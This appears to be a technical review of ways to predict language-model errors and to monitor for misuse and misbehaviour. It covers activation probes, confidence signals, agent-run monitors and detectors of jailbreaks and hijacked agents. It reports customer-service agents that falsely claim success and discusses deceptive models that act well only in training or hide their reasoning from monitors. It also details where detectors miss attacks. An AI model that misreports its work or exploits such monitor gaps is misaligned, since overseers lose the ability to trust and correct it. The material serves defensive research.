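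The probabilities that the base model assigns to the words of the prompt can also help predict its errors. A language model gives each token, which is a word or part of a word, a probability based on the preceding text. The token's surprisal is −log₂ of that probability, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used classifiers based on surprisal and three related measures to predict errors on sentences with idioms, metaphors and metonymy, such as "Washington" for the US government. The classifiers did substantially better than simple averages of the prompt's likelihood, especially for small models. On the hardest datasets, those averages often identified none of the larger models' errors.

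A predictor that uses only the prompt gives the same score to every answer to that prompt. It can help a developer decide which model to use, but it cannot identify which of two answers to the same prompt is wrong.

### Activations and output probabilities

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared probes with output confidence, which they computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer. The test used 500 trivia questions and seven small, mostly older models. These are the AUROCs:

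| Model | Parameters | Probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Output confidence did better for all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though each probe figure is the best of five positions in the text. With 500 questions, the gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 could be chance, but those for the two largest models are harder to explain that way. (The paper's abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the detailed results give 0.101.)

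A probe can read the activations before the model writes its first token. At that point, its AUROC was 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B. But predictors that need only the prompt can also be used this early. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, across questions, simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as hidden activations did, although the activations retained some signal for comparing two answers to the same question.

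Roy and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by shifting the activations along the direction the probe had learned. None of the 42 combinations of model and shift strength corrected any answers, so a direction that predicts errors doesn't necessarily help correct them.

### Stated confidence and repeated samples

Developers who can't see a model's activations or probabilities can ask it how confident it is. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested this on Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and had an AUROC of 0.47 for separating right answers from wrong ones, slightly worse than guessing. The style of an answer would not have helped users much either, because a classifier that used 15 visible features,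 such as length, readability and hedging, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55.

Agreement among five answers to the same question predicted wrong answers better than the length of a single answer, which was the best single-answer signal. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on mathematical word problems, while length had 0.513 on trivia and 0.680 on the word problems.

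Pandey and colleagues then withheld answers when the samples disagreed. On 103 factual questions, the system had originally given 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones, an accuracy of 43%. With withholding, it answered only 29 of the questions (28%), with 24 right and 5 wrong, an accuracy of 83%. Because 29 answers is a small sample, the true error rate among the answers it gives could still be as high as 33% at 95% confidence. On 76 questions with a false premise, such as a request for details about something that does not exist, the number of confidently invented answers fell from 57 to 2.

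This check takes five times as much computation, and it cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. Asking the model to rate its own ability instead of its confidence may take less computation. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), ability ratings improved predictions of correctness more than stated confidence did, even after controlling for prompt and answer length.

### Hard tasks, weak models and bad runs

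An agent's run can fail because the task is hard, because the model is weak, or because this particular attempt went wrong. Shi and Assunção (2026) point out in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that each cause calls for a different response. A developer might give up on a hard task or pass it to a person, switch from a weak model to a stronger one, and retry after a bad run.

AUROC does not distinguish these causes. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. A score that only identifies the hard tasks has an AUROC of 0.90, although it contains no information about any particular run. It would also be a poor guide to which runs to retry, because 90% of failures are on hard tasks, where a second attempt succeeds only 10% of the time.

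Shi and Assunção looked for the same pattern in 3,492 runs by seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified. Their main predictors used word frequencies in the record of a run, excluding the task description and the model's name. For comparison, they built two scores that use no information from the run. The difficulty score is the share of 16 other models that failed the task, and the ability score is the model's failure rate on other tasks.

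The table gives the AUROCs after 20 steps. The last two columns split the pairs of runs on the same task by whether the weaker or the stronger of the two models failed.

| Score | All pairs | Same task | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Ability | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Difficulty and ability | 0.929 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 0.317 |
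| Predictor, last 8 steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Predictor, whole run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

A predictor that recognised bad runs would score above 0.5 in both of the last two columns. These predictors fell below 0.5 when the stronger model was the one that failed, which suggests they had mostly learned to recognise weak models from their style of work. Adding the whole-run predictor to difficulty and ability lowered the overall AUROC by 0.001. For all 18 versions tested, including some based on a small neural language model, the change was statistically within the ±0.02 range that the team had chosen in advance as negligible.

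A predictor that only estimates how hard a task is can still be useful, since a developer with a new task does not have the results of 16 other models on it. But it helps more with deciding where to spend money than with deciding whether to stop a run.

#### Repeated attempts by the same model

Each model in that dataset attempted each task only once, so bad runs cannot be isolated directly from the data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used datasets in which the same model attempts the same task several times. The usual AUROC calculation compares pairs of runs, and more than 99.93% of those pairs involve different tasks or different models. When the researchers compared only repeated attempts by the same model at the same task, the AUROC early in a run was between 0.50 and 0.55 for most predictors, including probes on the model's activations.

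For weaker models, predictions made later in the run were more accurate. In a dataset of Llama 3 models, the AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, while for a stronger coding model it stayed close to 0.5 through twenty turns. Some earlier tests overstated accuracy by making predictions a quarter of the way through each run, which requires knowing how long the run will last. One published method's AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.57 when it made predictions after a fixed number of turns instead.

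*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the early signal is weak, using 147,002 runs by coding agents. After 20,000 tokens, none of the paper's predictors ranked attempts at the same task better than chance, even though the agents had already run tests in 88% of the runs in the main dataset. A small language model trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts had an AUROC of 0.50.

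#### Stopping, retrying and switching

Retrying could help, because bad runs are common. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the task and 42% to differences between runs of the same model. But it is hard to know which runs to abandon. Srinivasan and colleagues calculated what would have happened if agents had restarted from scratch whenever the predicted chance of success after 20,000 tokens was below the median. With a total budget of 75,000 tokens, restarting lowered the share of tasks solved in the main dataset from 46.2% to 41.5%. In 216 of 224 combinations of dataset, budget and threshold, letting the agent continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens on average.

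In two of the four datasets, restarts guided by the predictor beat random restarts by up to two percentage points. Nearly all of this gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks, where a restart was likely to discard a successful run. A comparison with random restarts can therefore make a predictor seem able to recognise bad runs when it can't.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate a monitor must be for stopping runs early to help. In one dataset, it needed an AUROC on repeated attempts of about 0.84 with a large budget and 0.93 with a smaller one. Other experiments suggest that when and how a run is restarted also matters. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that restarts succeeded 39% of the time from points where earlier measurements had shown a restart to be worthwhile, compared with 26% for continuing. A monitor in operation would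 not have those measurements. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) increased the share of problems solved from 66.6% to 71.8% by restarting runs with the abandoned run's code changes. Restarting from scratch on the same alarms solved 66.8%.

In Shi and Assunção's main dataset, a program that chose among seven models for each new task gained only 0.4 percentage points over always using the best one, and the uncertainty around that gain includes zero. For 86.8% of the tasks, at least one of the seven models succeeded, while the best single model solved 76.8%. Chance alone would produce a gap of about this size, since seven attempts are more likely to include a success than one.

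### Early warning and detection

A monitor with a perfect AUROC can still raise the alarm too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks for a monitor that gives a score at every token: classifying the finished response, detecting a failure already under way, and warning before the failure begins. Only a warning lets a developer stop or redirect the response before any of the failure appears.

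They tested this on responses that repeat themselves in a loop until they reach the limit of 4,096 tokens. For the evaluation, a language model marked where each loop began, and people checked these marks in the test data. They then set each threshold so that the monitor raised an alarm on at most 5% of normal responses in a separate validation set, and recorded when the first alarm came.

In the table, the length rule raises an alarm only when a response reaches the token limit. The repetition rule measures how much of the recent text repeats earlier text, and the probe uses the model's activations. The fourth column gives the share of detected loops whose first alarm came before the loop began.

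| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Warned in advance | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after the start |
| Apertus | Repetition rule | 0.9983 | 27% | 230 tokens after |
| Apertus | Probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | Length rule | 0.9988 | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama | Repetition rule | 0.9981 | 36% | 262 tokens after |
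| Llama | Probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | Length rule | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |
| Mistral | Repetition rule | 0.9974 | 20% | 301 tokens after |
| Mistral | Probe | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The length rule had the highest AUROC of these monitors on Llama and Mistral but never gave a warning before a loop. AUROC did not reflect the timing of alarms because it was calculated from only the highest score in each response, wherever that score occurred. On Mistral, the probe raised alarms on 99% of loops but was poor at warning of them in advance. The repetition rule was barely better at warning than alarms at random moments, which would have come before the loop 17% of the time on Mistral, 25% on Apertus and 34% on Llama.

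The probes may succeed partly by tracking how long a response has run, much as a clock beat a robot monitor. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a normal response would have ended. On prompts from new sources, the probes' warning rate fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. The false-alarm rate stayed below 1% on those prompts, so checking false alarms alone would not have revealed the problem.

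### Agents that wrongly report success

Detecting a failure after a run has ended is still useful if nobody has yet relied on the result. An airline's AI agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one. Advani (2026) calls this false success and, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studies it in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. Of these runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures the agent's last message claimed success.

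Advani trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to separate these 616 runs from the true successes. When it flagged 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flags were wrong. When it flagged 5%, it caught 51%, and 28% of the flags were wrong.

These results probably overstate how well the detector would do on new tasks. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the results correspond to an AUROC of 0.94, which the classifier achieved when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.825. By the same calculation, it would catch about 45% of false successes at a 10% flag rate, and about 70% of the flags would be wrong. When the classifier was transferred between airline and retail tasks, its AUROC fell below 0.7. However, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain raised a similar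 classifier's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83.

Language models acting as judges did worse than the classifier. Five judges with various instructions reached an AUROC of at most 0.64, even though some received the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished its work. Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes at a 10% flag rate, but this is not a fair comparison with the classifier's 72%. The reported precision implies that nearly half of the runs this judge was tested on were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have caught only slightly more than a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs.

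The classifier takes little enough compute to run on every conversation, but Advani recommends using it only to choose cases for review. When the stakes are high, developers should check the database directly for the promised change.

### Checking a map of failure-prone groups

A developer may want a readable map of failures, such as "the model fails more often on long documents". If someone tests dozens of such descriptions on a small dataset, a few will probably look convincing by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, present a method called JANUS for checking these patterns before reporting them:

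1. List yes-or-no properties of the inputs without looking at the errors in the audit data. Split the data into a discovery set and a held-out set.
2. In the discovery set, calculate the difference in error rate between inputs with each property and inputs without it.
3. Create decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the inputs. A decoy has no real connection with the errors, so its error difference shows what chance can produce.
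4. Choose a threshold that many real properties pass but few decoys do.
5. Report a property only if its error difference in the held-out set has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

If R of L real properties and D of K decoys pass a threshold, the estimated share of false discoveries is (L/K) × D/R. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. For example, if six of ten real properties pass, at most 12 of 200 decoys may pass.

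Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS on 160 questions that required a language model to look up codes in tables. The model was wrong on 65% of questions with a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which combined the long chain with other features. It confirmed no patterns in samples from two public benchmarks, although a search algorithm had found groups there with error rates of up to 93%.

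JANUS estimates the share of its discoveries that are false, but it doesn't guarantee that the true share stays below that estimate. When the team shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of simulated audits. With the same held-out check, Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, did so in 1.4% to 1.6%. In the real audit, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS at the same 10% target, so decoys offered no clear advantage. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's highest rate of false reports from about 8% to 4%.

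JANUS also misses most moderate differences in samples as small as the two benchmark samples, which contained 150 and 115 questions. In simulations, it confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points only 10% of the time with 150 questions and 4% of the time with 115. To be confirmed 80% of the time, a difference had to be about 37 points with 150 questions and 46 with 115. More data would help with large differences, but the held-out check would still reject a true difference of exactly ten points about half the time.

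## Misbehaviour detectors for deployed language models

A language model can also fail by doing what someone asks. It may help a user break into a computer system, or an agent may follow instructions that an attacker planted in an email. Developers run detectors that flag such requests and behaviour. Almost all the evidence that these detectors work consists of error rates on particular test sets.

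Many of the detectors classify requests without using the model's responses. A request for working malware counts as harmful even if the model would have refused. The detectors therefore have to learn the set of harmful requests, which does not change when developers retrain the model.

### The injury classifier

In 2022, the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to build a text generator that would never introduce an injury into a story. Filan interviewed the project's leader in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The generator received three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. A classifier checked that sentence for new injuries, and the system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one. Injuries stood in for a catastrophe that a future AI system must never cause, so the team wanted the classifier to work on any story.

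The team tested how often the classifier missed an injury in the generator's ordinary output, and how hard it was for people to write a passage containing an injury that it missed. Ziegler loosely connects these tests with two ways a deceptive AI system could behave well in training and badly later. It might fail at random but extremely rarely, or it might wait for a clear sign that training is over. A classifier that rejected everything would pass both tests, so raters also compared the quality of the text with and without the filter, and found that filtering did little harm.

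For adversarial training, people wrote passages that the classifier missed, and the team added these to the training data. This made it harder to fool the classifier with similar passages, but Ziegler thinks it probably made little difference for other kinds of passages. The training did not measurably change reliability on ordinary output. Ziegler found the results "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for many nines of reliability.

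The filter's reliability was not proven, and measuring very high reliability takes many labels. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99.999% of accepted sentences are free of new injuries, people would have to read about 300,000 accepted sentences and find no new injuries in any of them.

### Activation probes for Gemini

Running a second language model to check every request can double the cost of a service. An activation probe is much cheaper because it reuses numbers the base model has already computed. At a chosen layer, the base model represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers, its activation. If the activations of an n-token prompt are x₁ to xₙ, the simplest probe learns one list of weights w and gives the prompt the score

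(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n.

A probe raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained such probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks.

Averaging a probe's token scores works poorly on long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. Using the highest token score avoids this problem but can cause false alarms, since a prompt of a million tokens has a million chances to produce one high score. One probe that used the highest score raised false alarms on 82% of long, ordinary coding prompts. The team therefore selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, and trained it only on short prompts. Training an older design on long prompts gave similar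 accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

The table compares the simple averaging probe, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier. The second column shows whether the probes' training data included the same broad kind of input. Even where it did, the team made the test data differ in some way, for example by taking ordinary traffic from another Google product.

| Test inputs | In training | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
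|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | Yes | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding requests, very long | No | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | Yes | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate security conversations | Yes | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Misses* | | | | |
| Short attack requests | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests, very long | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
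| Attack requests over several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and in automated red teaming another model writes them. The new design largely solved the problem with length, but it still missed more than 40% of the red-teaming prompts and more than a quarter of attack requests spread over several turns, even though its training data included conversations similar to the latter. No method was best on every kind of input. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both kinds of attack, but it still missed one red-teaming prompt in five and raised more false alarms on legitimate security work.

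Some of these percentages come from few cases. The reported rates for legitimate security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably contained 61 such conversations. The selected probe's 11.5% would then be seven false alarms, and its true rate could be as high as 20% at 95% confidence.

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on legitimate security work. The weighting reflects how rare attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million prompts and raise about 7,000 false alarms, a precision of 1.3%.

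A cascade reduces some of these errors by sending doubtful cases to a language model. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and abstains on the rest, which the language model classifies. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and most overlapped.

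Google DeepMind used these findings when it put probes into the public versions of Gemini. The thresholds were chosen to minimise measured error on one mixture of data, so they do not bound either error rate on any other mixture.

### Monitoring an agent at every token

Scoring an agent's session after every token can show when it turns harmful, which a single score for the prompt cannot. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that scores the session this way, so an alarm can interrupt a response. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and runs on Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. It keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. If the model refuses a harmful request, the score should rise during the request and fall during the refusal.

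Learning this requires labels for parts of a conversation. A language model judge divided each recorded session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then worked through a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. When an answer was uncertain, the judge moved to more specific questions or followed both possible answers. A chunk received a label only if every path led to the same verdict. This produced more than a million labelled chunks, mostly from sessions in which an automated red teamer tried to get an agent to misbehave.

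The team set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On sessions held out from training, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that monitored the text. Probes usually do worse than language models. This one was trained on the judge's labels and tested on labels from the same process, so some of its advantage may come from learning how this judge separates defensive from offensive work. The test also excluded chunks without a settled verdict, which include many of the cases that are hardest to classify.

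Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam, in which the attackers adapted to the model's responses. With the probe, the estimated share of successful attacks fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. An attack counted as blocked if the alarm came by the end of the response, when some of the harmful text might already have reached the user. Gray Swan's sessions had also supplied starting points for the training data, so the attacks were not from a wholly new source.

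Running the probe on one additional graphics processor slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Dealing with the alarms could be a larger burden on people. If one session in 1,000 involved misuse and the probe caught all of it, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 50 false alarms for each correct one. The false-alarm rate on everyday sessions may be lower, because the team chose challenging harmless sessions for validation.

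The 5% limit would hold as a conformal guarantee only if customers' harmless sessions were exchangeable with the validation sessions. That is unlikely because the validation sessions came mostly from a red teamer.

### Thresholds after a model update

Retraining the base model changes its activations, so the same probe gives the same prompt a different score. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on linear probes that detect harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the base model with an updated version without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested 16 updates of public language models, two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

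The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The two groups differed in the kind of update and the prompt format, so the results do not show which updates are riskiest. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in the comparisons where the rate doubled or halved.

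An update that raises all of a detector's scores equally keeps them in the same order but increases false alarms at a fixed threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of them. Suppose an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations. The threshold is then only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean and flags 15%. Real updates also changed how widely the scores were spread. A formula based on the new mean and standard deviation predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, including 17 of the 22 where the rate had moved substantially.

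Engineers who check only the AUROC would therefore miss most of the damage. When Shire and Kim applied an AUROC-based rule to many layers of the models, it flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. A check based on the mean and spread of the new scores of stored harmless prompts flagged 91.8% of those cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the remaining cases.

The repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceed. This needs no new labels. It returned the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first group of comparisons. The stored prompts must be harmless, because any misuse among them raises the threshold and lets more misuse through.

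Shire and Kim acknowledge that their recalibration has no finite-sample guarantee. Engineers can get one if the harmless prompts come from the population that uses the model. By the conformal rule for ranked scores, 99 such prompts are enough to limit the false-alarm rate to 1% on average. With 299, engineers can set the threshold at the highest score and be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%. They have to repeat the calibration after every update, and a threshold this high is likely to miss more misbehaviour.

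The new threshold restores the false-alarm rate, but the probe may no longer detect every kind of harm. In a test with deliberately altered updates, the probe sometimes became worse at detecting one category of harm, and neither the AUROC-based rule nor the check on scores for harmless prompts flagged the change. Scoring labelled harmful prompts from each category did detect it.

### Precision for hijacked agents

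An agent is hijacked when it follows instructions that an attacker has placed in text it reads while working, such as an email or a web page. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that examine the record of an agent's actions after a session ends. An alarm sends the session to an analyst but comes too late to prevent the harm.

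One detector, a logistic regression, used the number of calls to each tool and ten other features, such as session length. On AgentDrift, a benchmark of simulated sessions, it had an AUROC of 0.879. Its threshold was set to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for each correct one. If it still caught 80% of attacks in use, then out of 1,000 sessions it would send an analyst 16 of the 20 attacks and about 195 harmless sessions.

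At the same threshold, precision would be about 80% if half of all sessions were attacks, roughly the share in the benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied this share. Precision also varied with the mix of harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, it ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending only on the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks.

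Tools absent from the training data caused a different problem. One detector counted calls to known tools, so it got no useful information from calls to unfamiliar ones. Another version represented unfamiliar tools by numbers that training had never adjusted. When fewer than about half the calls in the test went to tools from the training data, detectors ranked below others they had previously outranked. Hiding some tool names during training largely removed this reversal.

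None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52) on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded runs by several language models. Yet one of these designs reached 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo. In both benchmarks, surface details such as recurring phrases separated attacks from normal sessions, so a detector could score well without learning to recognise a hijacking.

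AlignmentCheck uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. It was not trained on either benchmark, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. But with an openly available model as the judge and the standard rule for raising alarms, only 9.6% of its alarms would be correct at a 2% attack rate.

### Guarantees and current practice

None of these detectors has a proven limit on its miss rate, and none of the reported false-alarm rates is guaranteed to hold on live traffic. The injury classifier, the Gemini probes, the Beam probe and the agent detectors all have measured rates. Some also have uncertainty ranges, but these describe how much the result might vary with another sample from the same source.

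Developers can bound the false alarm rate because harmless traffic is plentiful and most users are not trying to trigger false alarms. Bounding the miss rate would require a random sample of future harmful requests, but people who intend harm can change their requests once a detector is in place. The selected Gemini probe, for instance, did far better on known jailbreaks than on automated red teaming, so its overall miss rate depends on the future mix of the two, which is unknown. Developers can still guarantee a miss rate for each category with enough random examples, and state that new categories have no guarantee.

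Developers use probes as one part of a larger system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own internal use of AI. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. Such layers can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. If the later layers receive only the cases that the probes flag, the probes' misses matter most, because those cases get no further review.

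Demand for monitors that use internal activations is growing as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. A monitor that reads only the text may therefore miss a plan the model never writes down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood effects and limits, and warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.
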